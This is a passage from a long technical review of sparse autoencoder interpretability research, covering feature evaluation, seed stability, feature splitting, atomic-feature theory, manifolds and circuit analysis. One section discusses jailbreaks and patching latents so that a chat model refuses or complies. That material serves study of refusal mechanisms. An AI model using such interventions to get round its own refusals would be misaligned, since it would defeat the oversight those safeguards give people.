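Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses the problem of lucky matches. If someone tests 512 latents for a link with sentiment and accepts a one in 20 chance of error for each, about 26 will pass even if none has any real link. The proposed remedy is a statistical method called knockoffs. For each latent, it creates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no information of its own about the label. A classifier then receives all the latents and all the copies. The statistic for latent j is

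Wⱼ = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its copy|

For an irrelevant latent, W should be positive as often as negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method picks the lowest threshold τ for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −τ) / (number of latents with W ≥ τ) ≤ 0.1

so that, on average, no more than a tenth of the selected latents should be false discoveries. On film reviews, with the 512 most active latents from one layer of Pythia-70M, it selected 129.

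The guarantee holds only if the copies have the right distribution, and Enkhbayar used Gaussian copies. Latent values, unlike Gaussian values, are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the real error rate could be higher than a tenth. Enkhbayar also treats the other 383 latents as noise, but the test does not show that they are. A latent for film titles may be unrelated to sentiment and still be a good feature, and a latent weakly linked to sentiment may fail to reach the threshold.

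The method is a sensible guard against chance associations when a researcher searches a large dictionary for latents linked to a label, but it doesn't show where the link comes from. In a random network, a latent for the word "terrible" would also be associated with bad reviews, and the method could well select it.

The most ambitious proposal, Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), argues that researchers have kept adding scores without deciding what a dictionary is for. Zhang and Wang say a dictionary's latents should be "atomic interpretable units", basic terms people can use to explain what a model does. They derive five requirements from this: each latent should stand for one concept, each concept should have only one latent, the dictionary should cover all the concepts of interest, every latent should be used, and only a few should be active at a time.

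They also propose a stricter interpretability test. A language model reads a latent's description and three texts, on which the latent's value was low, medium and high, and has to order the texts by that value. Only a completely correct order counts, so guessing succeeds one time in six. In a check with 80 artificial latents, this test scored the correct description higher than one that confused medium and high values for all 80, while scoring based on whether a latent fires did so for at most 22.

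Zhang and Wang applied the test to more than 600 autoencoders and separated the dominant latents, which account for the largest share of the total latent value on an average input, from the rest. Dominant latents scored 61.8 per cent and the rest 64.1 per cent. This small difference did not appear in JumpReLU autoencoders, and an average over all latents would not show it. Dominant latents also had more near-duplicates. In one autoencoder, a latent for "the" and a latent for possessives such as "whose" had decoder directions with a similarity of 0.74, although they rarely fired together. Each could have a good description, so the overlap would be found only by comparing the two.

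Dominance depends only on the latents' values, and a large value does not necessarily have a large effect on the output. The measurement therefore does not establish the paper's claim that these latents contribute most to the model's computation. The framework starts from a set of concepts that people want to explain, which fits the view that features depend on the purpose of a description. If those concepts were words, a dictionary with one latent for every token, taken from a random network, would meet most of the five requirements.

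Even with these repairs, scores still need to be compared with those of a network or an autoencoder that has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a new design also train the three restricted versions and report the gap for each score separately. This takes little compute by the standards of the field, about 12 hours on one processor for each autoencoder.

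### Bad scores and bad latents

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that these results discredit the scores but not necessarily the latents. Korznikov and colleagues accept this, and describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. If a trained and a random network receive the same average score, the trained network's latents may still be better in ways the score doesn't measure.

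If that is right, other measurements should distinguish trained networks and autoencoders from untrained ones, and some do. Latents become less tied to single tokens in later layers of trained networks, but not of random ones. Fully trained autoencoders reconstruct activations much better than those with a completely frozen encoder or decoder. Chanin's autoencoder with random weights scored well below the trained one on interpretability, probing and causal editing. These results are convincing evidence that autoencoders gain something from training, and that they find something in trained networks that random networks lack.

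Good explained variance is weak evidence that individual latents are correct. On artificial activations, where the true features are known, most sparse autoencoder designs reached good explained variance even though their latents missed nearly all the true features.

A related defence is that latents should be judged in groups, because several of them may represent a concept together. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with probes that used five latents, and found that the best restricted versions scored between 3 and 8 per cent below fully trained autoencoders. They count this against the defence. Full training was consistently ahead, though, and for the BatchTopK autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B its lead was larger than with one latent. Even if the defence succeeds, the method loses much of its appeal, because researchers usually label, monitor and alter latents one at a time.

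If the scores cannot show that latents are bad, as the reply implies, they cannot show that latents are good either. Yet a convincing description together with an accurate probe was often the main evidence that a latent stood for something the model had learned. Claims about particular latents therefore need their own controls. For example, someone who finds a latent for sarcasm could train the same autoencoder on a random version of the model, search it just as hard, and check whether any latent there detects sarcasm equally well. If one does, the original latent may still be useful for finding sarcastic texts, but its accuracy is not evidence that the model learned to recognise sarcasm.

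## Whether different sparse autoencoders find the same features

A researcher who finds a latent for sarcasm can retrain the autoencoder and check whether the latent appears again. If a layer's activations are sums of one true set of features, and training recovers them, the second autoencoder should learn the same directions in a different order. An autoencoder with more latents should learn those directions and others. One trained on different texts should share the features that occur in both sets of texts. A latent that disappears whenever the random seed, the number of latents or the data changes is a poor candidate for a feature of the network.

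Separate training runs can make the same mistake, so agreement between them does not prove that their latents are correct. Absorption, for example, lowers the loss in every run, so two autoencoders may well agree on a latent that merges "dog" with "golden retriever". Disagreement is a problem mainly for people who think there is one right list of features, because people who think features depend on the purpose of the description already expect several usable dictionaries.

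### Changing the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one MLP of the small model Pythia-160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

They paired the latents of the two dictionaries one to one, as the MCC does, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

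Matches this close cannot be due to chance, but 0.7 is still a loose threshold because it allows the two directions to be about 45 degrees apart. The merged direction in the earlier absorption example would count as a match for both "dog" and "golden retriever".

Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many seeds were added. Many of these latents were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, but its similarity to the latent it was paired with in another dictionary was about 0.10. Any single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another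 run would find.

There was more agreement between autoencoders in a larger experiment. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on GPT-2's residual stream. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

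These numbers are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used wider dictionaries and an MLP and also required the encoder directions to match. Width probably accounts for part of the difference, because they found less overlap between wider dictionaries of the same model.

The stable latents also mattered more to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable latents, and groups of unstable ones that were four times as large. An unstable latent fires on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average and a stable one on 0.44 per cent, so the larger groups fired more in total, but switching them off did much less damage. Unstable latents tended to respond to surface details, and 39 per cent of their descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents. These results are reassuring about the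 common latents, but less so for someone looking for a rare concept.

Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which interpretability scores failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared. Stability is therefore better evidence than interpretability that the autoencoder has found something specific to a trained network.

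It would be a mistake to choose a design for its stability alone, as their comparison of designs on GPT-2 shows.

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |

The L1 design is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least well. TopK, one of the two least stable designs, recovered the most features in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. A strong penalty can push every run towards the same wrong features.

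Gerasimov and colleagues propose that unstable latents often come from a shared region of activation space in which different runs learn different axes. They tested this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents approximated those of other runs well.

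This explains how two dictionaries can differ latent by latent and still cover much the same region. However, the shared region in GPT-2 is large, with an effective dimension of at least 450, or 59 to 65 per cent of the layer's 768 dimensions. The figure for the stable latents was about 80 per cent. Two runs could cover most of a region that size without having found the same hidden structure. Gerasimov and colleagues also do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

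### Similar scores from different latents

The seed experiments don't show whether a researcher could notice such differences from the usual scores. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared them with references trained on 500 million. In many settings, the autoencoders trained on less data came close to the references on reconstruction and several other scores. They then compared the latents using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

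| Design | Training activations | Same partner for encoder and decoder | Also at least 0.7 similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

With 5 million activations, the BatchTopK autoencoder preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but only one in fifty of its latents closely matched a latent in the reference. Latents that are paired but only moderately similar can have quite different meanings. In one pair from the ReLU autoencoders, the first latent responded to words about cancer and other diseases, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

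The first column of percentages probably overstates the agreement. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, both latents have the same index number. With thousands of latents in each dictionary, this would be very unlikely unless both autoencoders had started from the same random weights. Latents that started out identical and changed only a little during training would still match. Paulo and Belrose warn of the same problem with Gemma Scope, whose developers told them that every autoencoder had the same seed.

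Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the latents must converge as the amount of data grows, provided that the loss has a single best dictionary and training gets close to it. The low match rates could therefore be due to too little data, training that stopped at a poor solution, or a loss with no single best dictionary, and more data would fix only the first of these.

### Splitting, stitching and meta-autoencoders

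A wider dictionary can also replace one latent with several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, that became three latents in a larger dictionary. One responded to letters in base64, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encoded text. If a still larger dictionary divides these again, it is unclear which width gives the real features.

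In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They devised one method to test completeness and another to test whether latents are atomic.

The first method, stitching, adds latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction error, the latent supplies information that was missing. If the error grows, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used decoder similarity as a guide. On GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller autoencoder tended to reduce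 the error, and the others tended to increase it.

In a comparison of a dictionary of 768 latents with one of 1,536, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents (43 per cent) had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it fired, the smaller autoencoder's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing some features altogether, as well as being less detailed.

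Leask and colleagues could not just add latents that had counterparts in the smaller dictionary, so they replaced those counterparts with them. Alternating between additions and swaps, they went in stages from 768 latents to 12,288, and on average the error fell at each stage. Stitching can show that a dictionary is incomplete, but it cannot rule out that a larger one would contain something new. In their series, the error was still falling at 98,304 latents.

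Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller ones, which suggests that they combine those latents rather than split them. For example, a latent for blue squares would resemble both a latent for blue and a latent for square, like the object latents in the egg-and-cube network.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It used 2,304 units, called meta-latents, to reconstruct 49,152 directions, with about four meta-latents for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that begin with a capital E.

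The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance of the directions. Four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 7 per cent, so the latents have parts in common. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of about the same width.

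Leask and colleagues conclude that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations rather than atomic. Their evidence that latents share parts is good, but it does not quite establish that conclusion. Prieto and colleagues showed that a network can give overlapping directions to words that often occur together. A model could therefore have a separate variable for Einstein whose direction overlaps with "scientist", and a meta-SAE would still find "scientist" in it. Most of the parts that the meta-SAE finds for Einstein would also fit Leonhard Euler, so whatever distinguishes Einstein must lie largely in the part it did not explain.

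### The atomic theory

A theory from October 2026 defends the idea of a single true set. Peng and colleagues, in their work on atomic features, start from the linear representation hypothesis and ask when it allows only one dictionary. They make three assumptions:

- Every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features, with strengths that are never negative.
- Different combinations of a few features always produce clearly different activations.
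- Every possible set of K features occurs somewhere, with strengths that vary freely.

The theorem covers any alternative dictionary that also reproduces every activation exactly and whose sparse combinations are just as easy to tell apart. Such a dictionary cannot reproduce every activation with fewer than K active latents each. If it has fewer directions than the true dictionary, it must sometimes use at least 2K of them. If it has the same number of directions and the same K, it is the true dictionary in a different order. The classical result of Hillar and Sommer applied only to dictionaries of equal width, so this theorem rules out many more alternatives.

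To explain the idea, Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for the pair. The word saves space, but to describe a tree on its own, the person needs another word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the unwanted part. If t is the direction for "tree" and s is a perpendicular direction for "sidewalk", then "sidewalktree" is t + s and "nosidewalk" is −s.

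| Scene | Words needed with "tree" and "sidewalk" | Words needed with "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" |
|---|---|---|
| tree by a sidewalk (t + s) | 2 | 1 |
| tree alone (t) | 1 | 2 |
| sidewalk alone (s) | 1 | impossible |

Suppose one vocabulary has the words t for "tree" and s for "sidewalk", and another has t + s and −s. The second cannot describe a sidewalk without a tree, because no sum of t + s and −s with non-negative strengths equals s. The first is therefore better if sidewalks sometimes appear without trees.

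The theorem's assumption about strengths excludes a third vocabulary, with "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree", which may seem to be a counterexample because it needs only one word for each of the three scenes. A scene with a large tree and a narrow sidewalk might be 3t + s, which is not a multiple of t + s, so an exact description still takes two words. The same assumption excludes the latents for blue squares, because they replace two active latents with one only if colour and shape always appear in fixed proportions.

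In practice, an autoencoder does not have to reconstruct a scene exactly. It can approximate the scene 3t + s as 2t + 2s, the nearest multiple of t + s, which captures 80 per cent of the squared length with a single latent. An autoencoder with spare latents and a tight limit on how many may be active could well make that error.

The second result, the recovery principle, allows for approximation. It concerns a dictionary with m directions, fewer than the number of features, trained on one particular collection of texts. The number of active latents must equal the true K, and the error must be within a constant factor of the best possible. No feature may always accompany another, although a version of the result covers families of parents and children. The dictionary then contains a close match for every feature i that satisfies

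pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of texts in which feature i occurs, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant that does not depend on m. The reason is roughly that a dictionary of the m most common features would have an error of about T(m), so the error of a nearly optimal dictionary cannot be much larger. Getting a frequent feature wrong would add more error than this allows.

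The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, T(m) is proportional to 1/m, and the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of m. Even with C equal to 1, a dictionary of 131,072 latents would be guaranteed to contain only about 360 true features. Peng and colleagues report recovering many more in simulations. But as Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data, ordinary training does not always come close enough to the best solution for the principle to apply, even with the right width and L0.

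### Tests across widths and datasets

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn each text into a single vector. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. In the autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the latents for gemini-embedding-2 and 69 per cent for llama-embed-nemotron-8b had a match in every larger autoencoder, with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7.

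That threshold would count "dog" and an equal mixture of "dog" and "golden retriever" as the same feature, so their second measure is more informative. It requires the two latents' values to have a correlation of at least 0.7 across texts. If one dog text in five is about a golden retriever, a latent for all dogs and a latent for golden retrievers would have a correlation of only about 0.45, so they would not count as a match. By this measure, 60 and 66 per cent of the latents persisted.

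They also trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on separate datasets, such as one built from Wikipedia and another that excluded it. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the latents in one autoencoder had a match in the other. For principal components, the median share with a match was 1 per cent and the highest was 15 per cent. Similarity between the datasets therefore does not explain the latents' matches on its own, because it should have made the principal components match as well.

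The theory predicts that a general latent lost through splitting will return when the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues tested this with the first letters of words. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on nearly all words beginning with "a". At 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24 per cent of words beginning with "ab" and 34 per cent of those beginning with "ap", and separate latents fired on the rest. At 131,072 latents, a latent for "a" again fired on more than 90 per cent of both groups, and the dictionary also had latents for the two-letter beginnings.

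Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", their term for latents that combine several true features. If a dictionary has room for only one pet latent, it learns a general one with a little "dog" and "cat" mixed in. If it has room for two, the best pair is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, they found one that fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest dictionary had a separate latent for each. This analysis treats the largest dictionary's latents as the true features, so it cannot test whether those latents are themselves molecules.

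In these experiments, Peng and colleagues changed the number of active latents along with the width, allowing 32 in the smaller dictionaries and 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller ones too, the "a" latent no longer disappeared temporarily. They take this as a sign that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that a low L0 mixes features.

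### How the two results fit together

Most of Leask and colleagues' results are compatible with the finding that about 70 per cent of latents persist. Both groups find that small dictionaries are incomplete, as the recovery principle predicts. They also measure different things. Peng and colleagues count how many latents of a small dictionary survive in a large one, while stitching is used to count how many latents of a large dictionary are new. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, which is 2 per cent of a dictionary with 131,072. The other 98 per cent could be true features, combinations or accidents of training without affecting the 70 per cent figure.

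The real disagreement is over whether latents in large dictionaries are atomic. Leask and colleagues increased the width of their GPT-2 dictionaries 128-fold, while the average number of active latents (L0) stayed between 35 and 44. Under the atomic theory, widening dictionaries this way would produce latents that combine several features, such as the one for Einstein. A fair test would be to train wide dictionaries on GPT-2 at several higher values of L0 and apply a meta-SAE to each. If the theory is right, the latents should become harder to decompose as L0 rises.

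Existing comparisons of autoencoders trained with different seeds suggest the opposite. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds when they allowed more active latents, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share of a TopK dictionary rose from 5 to 12 per cent as the number of active latents rose from 32 to 80. If 32 were too few, raising the number should have brought the runs closer together. The atomic theory could still be right if the true number for GPT-2 were below 32, but then a low L0 would not explain the decomposition of Einstein.

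The kind of activation may also matter. An embedding model summarises a whole text in one vector, so its features may be mostly topics and properties of texts. The residual stream of a language model also contains intermediate results that later layers need. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next test. They mainly compare autoencoders with different widths and datasets, while the strongest evidence against a single true set of features comes from autoencoders trained with different seeds. For now, the atomic theory is a good account of the common features of embedding models, but only a conjecture about language models.

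### Features that are not single directions

Both sides of this debate assume that a feature, if features exist, has one direction. Others argue that some features need several dimensions. The standard example is the days of the week. According to Leask and colleagues, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that a group of GPT-2 latents together reconstructs the names of the days as points around a cycle.

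Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, with Monday at the point (1, 0). Tuesday and Sunday then have the same first coordinate, 0.62. The second coordinate distinguishes them but places Monday between Thursday and Friday. Only the two coordinates together show that each day is next to the following one. The choice of axes is also arbitrary, since rotating them gives an equally good description. If the feature is the position on the circle, the network represents it with the whole plane rather than with any one direction in it.

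In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied features that vary continuously along a manifold, meaning a curve or surface such as a circle. They trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points all round a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, the autoencoder used different latents for different arcs of the circle.

Adding tiles lowers the penalty. If n directions are evenly spaced and each point is an exact sum of its two nearest, the latent values add up on average to

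tan(π/n) / (π/n)

This is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. All three dictionaries describe the same circle, and nothing in the data has split, but a researcher who looked at the latents one by one would report 4, 8 or 24 features.

Tiling can also use up latents that would otherwise represent rare features. Suppose the circle is relevant to one token in ten and the penalty weight λ is 0.1. Going from 8 latents to 24 lowers the average loss by about 0.0005, or 0.00003 for each extra latent. A latent for a simple feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would lower it by only 0.000009, so training would use the extra latents to tile the circle. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the loss on one very common manifold keeps falling slowly as latents are added. Nearly all of the 100 million latents went to that manifold, and the autoencoder found only 3 million features.

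They leave open whether tiling happens in real networks, and one of their results suggests that it may not. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped tiling and adding latents soon stopped helping. This is probably because a latent uses its threshold to pick out a narrow arc, and a threshold that gives the right arc at distance 1 gives a wider one at distance 2. If a language model represents "Monday" more strongly in some sentences than in others, autoencoders may not tile its circle of weekdays.

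Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish tiling from a second solution, in which a small group of latents spans the whole space that contains the manifold. This could explain some of the disagreement between seeds, because each run can learn different axes for the same space. A single circle would not cause many mismatches. With four evenly spaced latents, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which gives a similarity of at least 0.71, just enough for a match. But in a space of ten dimensions, a direction can have a similarity of only 0.32 to the closest positive or negative axis. Two runs could therefore both capture such a manifold perfectly and have no matching latents.

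Prieto and colleagues had already traced such circles to ordinary features that tend to occur together. Peng and colleagues add that correlations can produce curved shapes even if the features' directions are unrelated, and that small sets of latents recover such shapes for dates and colours. This reply to the rival account is plausible for weekdays, which are seven separate things, but less natural for a continuous quantity such as an angle or a date, which separate features would have to divide at arbitrary points.

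### What each design can find

Different designs can also find different features because they can represent different things. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the encoder. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so these designs build in the assumption that such a boundary can separate each concept from the others. In a TopK autoencoder, only a fixed number of latents, those with the highest activations, can fire on each input, so a concept needs its own range of angles. Fixing the number also builds in the assumption that all concepts need about the same number of latents.

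Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on artificial clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU had low F1 scores for a cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest. TopK had large reconstruction errors for concepts with more dimensions than its limit on active latents. They found the same weaknesses in a small language model trained on formal languages and in a vision model. A concept that doesn't fit a design's assumptions may therefore be missing from every dictionary of that design, whatever the random seed.

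Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give exact conditions for ReLU latents to isolate a concept. They treat a concept as a set of points in activation space. Its convex hull is the region that a rubber band stretched around those points would enclose. For a finite set of examples, a single latent can fire on every point in the concept and no others only if the concept's hull does not overlap the hull of the other points. A group of latents, counted as active only when all of them fire, can do this as long as no other point lies inside the concept's hull.

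Each day in the circle of days of the week meets the condition, because it is a corner of a seven-sided figure. "Monday or Thursday" fails for a single latent, since the line between the two days crosses the hull of the other five, but a group of latents can pick out the pair. If one concept forms a ring around another, no group of ReLU latents can separate the inner concept, however wide the dictionary is, because the ring's hull contains it. Zhang and colleagues prove only what suitable latents could represent, so training may still fail to find a concept that meets the condition.

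Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder called SpaDE to avoid these limits. Each of its latents responds to how close an activation is to a learned point, rather than how far it extends in a learned direction. The number of active latents can vary between inputs. On the artificial clusters, SpaDE had high F1 scores for both the separable and inseparable concepts.

SpaDE also makes an assumption about the data. Its latent values must add up to 1, so when one rises, others must fall. That suits clusters, where each point belongs mainly to one group, but it conflicts with the view that an activation is a sum of independent features. For example, a text can be entirely in French and entirely about football, but SpaDE could not give the latents for both their highest value. Hindupur and colleagues recommend choosing a design that fits the known geometry of the data, but much of the geometry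 of a language model's activations is unknown, and researchers are using the autoencoder to find it.

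## Whether the network uses what the autoencoder finds

A latent can score well and appear in every training run without affecting the network's output. Researchers test for an effect by changing the latent's value while the network is running and checking whether the output changes. This test applies Harding's use criterion to latents, whose descriptions are only guesses.

### Ablation, patching and steering

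An autoencoder divides an activation into a reconstruction and a remainder:

x = Σ zⱼdⱼ + b + ε

Here zⱼ is the value of latent j, dⱼ is its decoder direction, b is a constant vector and ε is whatever the reconstruction misses. Researchers who edit a single latent usually leave the remainder in place. Changing the latent's value from z to z′ then gives

x′ = x + (z′ − z)d

Ablation sets z′ to zero, or to the latent's average value over many texts. Patching sets it to the value the latent has on another text. Steering adds a chosen multiple of d regardless of the latent's value, so it can push towards a concept the text does not contain. If a latent has the value 3 on this text and 1 on another, ablation to zero subtracts 3d, patching subtracts 2d, and steering at strength 10 adds 10d. The later layers then process x′ with their weights unchanged.

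Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure the result with a score m, such as log P("are") − log P("is") for the next word. The effect of patching a latent from "The teachers" into "The teacher" is

effect = m(with the patched value) − m(without it)

Testing every latent this way would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect by multiplying the slope of m by the change in the latent's value. This estimate can be wrong when m has a threshold. Suppose m is zero until z reaches 1 and then rises by one for each unit of z. Moving z from 0 to 3 raises m by 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Using the average slope at ten points between the two values gives an estimate of 2.1. Marks and colleagues use an average of this kind because the simpler estimate was too low in the earliest layers.

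### What evidence about refusal can support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues classify such experiments using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates correlational, interventional and counterfactual evidence. Evidence on one rung does not support claims on the rung above. They apply the ladder to a chat model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies when given a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the refusal.

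| Evidence | Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Activations at one layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it covers new jailbreaks |
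| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, a certain change would have led to refusal | The change would have prevented this particular answer | What would happen on other prompts |

If a latent fires on harmful requests, that is only correlational evidence that the network uses it to refuse them. Even if the latent's description is accurate, whatever makes it fire may cause the refusal by a separate route. If ablating the latent makes refusals less frequent, the latent itself must affect refusal, at least on the tested prompts.

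An intervention that produces refusal does not show that the model needs the latent to refuse. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues repeat Heimersheim and Nanda's recommendation to test both directions. Here, a researcher would patch the latent's value from a refused request into a harmless one to see whether the model now refuses, then patch the harmless value into the refused request to see whether it now complies. If the second patch has no effect, the latent may be irrelevant, or the model may be able to refuse by another route.

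Researchers can look for counterfactual evidence by running a network twice on the same prompt and changing one value the second time. A doctor cannot treat the same patient twice in this way. The result also depends on what the researcher holds fixed. For example, attention can be frozen or allowed to shift in response to the change. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues list open problems, including when patching a transformer answers a counterfactual question.

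Sometimes the autoencoder has no latent to test. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good latents for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chats did. A researcher using an autoencoder trained on pretraining text could therefore find no refusal latent, even in a model that regularly refuses harmful requests.

### Circuits made of latents

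Marks and colleagues looked for circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that account for one behaviour. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They then studied sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject, such as "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does" and not "do". To test a circuit, they set every latent and remainder outside it to its average value and calculated

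faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the score when every part is at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. Fewer than 100 latents and remainders accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. Ablating just a few parts of the circuit was also enough to eliminate the performance.

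The parts that people can understand explain less than this. For sentences with a relative clause, the circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand had 86 parts and a faithfulness of 0.21. Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, some detect the start of the clause, and others promote the matching verb form. The comparison with neurons is also open to dispute. Marks and colleagues count every entry of an activation as a neuron, including entries of the residual stream, even though the network applies no threshold to those entries individually. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues, contrary to Marks and colleagues, that neurons can form small circuits.

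Marks and colleagues' experiment with a classifier is more convincing. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from biographies of nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the right answer perfectly in training. The classifier's circuit contained 67 latents. They looked at the texts on which each latent fired and the words it promoted, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and ablated them. They then tested the edited classifier on biographies of equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

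| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The neurons did worse even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose them but not the latents. People predicted from the descriptions which latents made the classifier depend on gender, and the predictions held in a new test. This is good interventional evidence about the 55 latents as a group, but it provides little evidence about any one of them. It also provides little evidence about how Pythia itself uses gender to predict the next word, because the classifier was added to Pythia.

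### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used a transcoder with 30 million latents, each of which reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active latent raises or lowers the activation of later latents, and kept the most influential connections to form an attribution graph.

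In one example, Haiku is prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas and correctly answers "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. These combine with latents for naming a capital to activate latents that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

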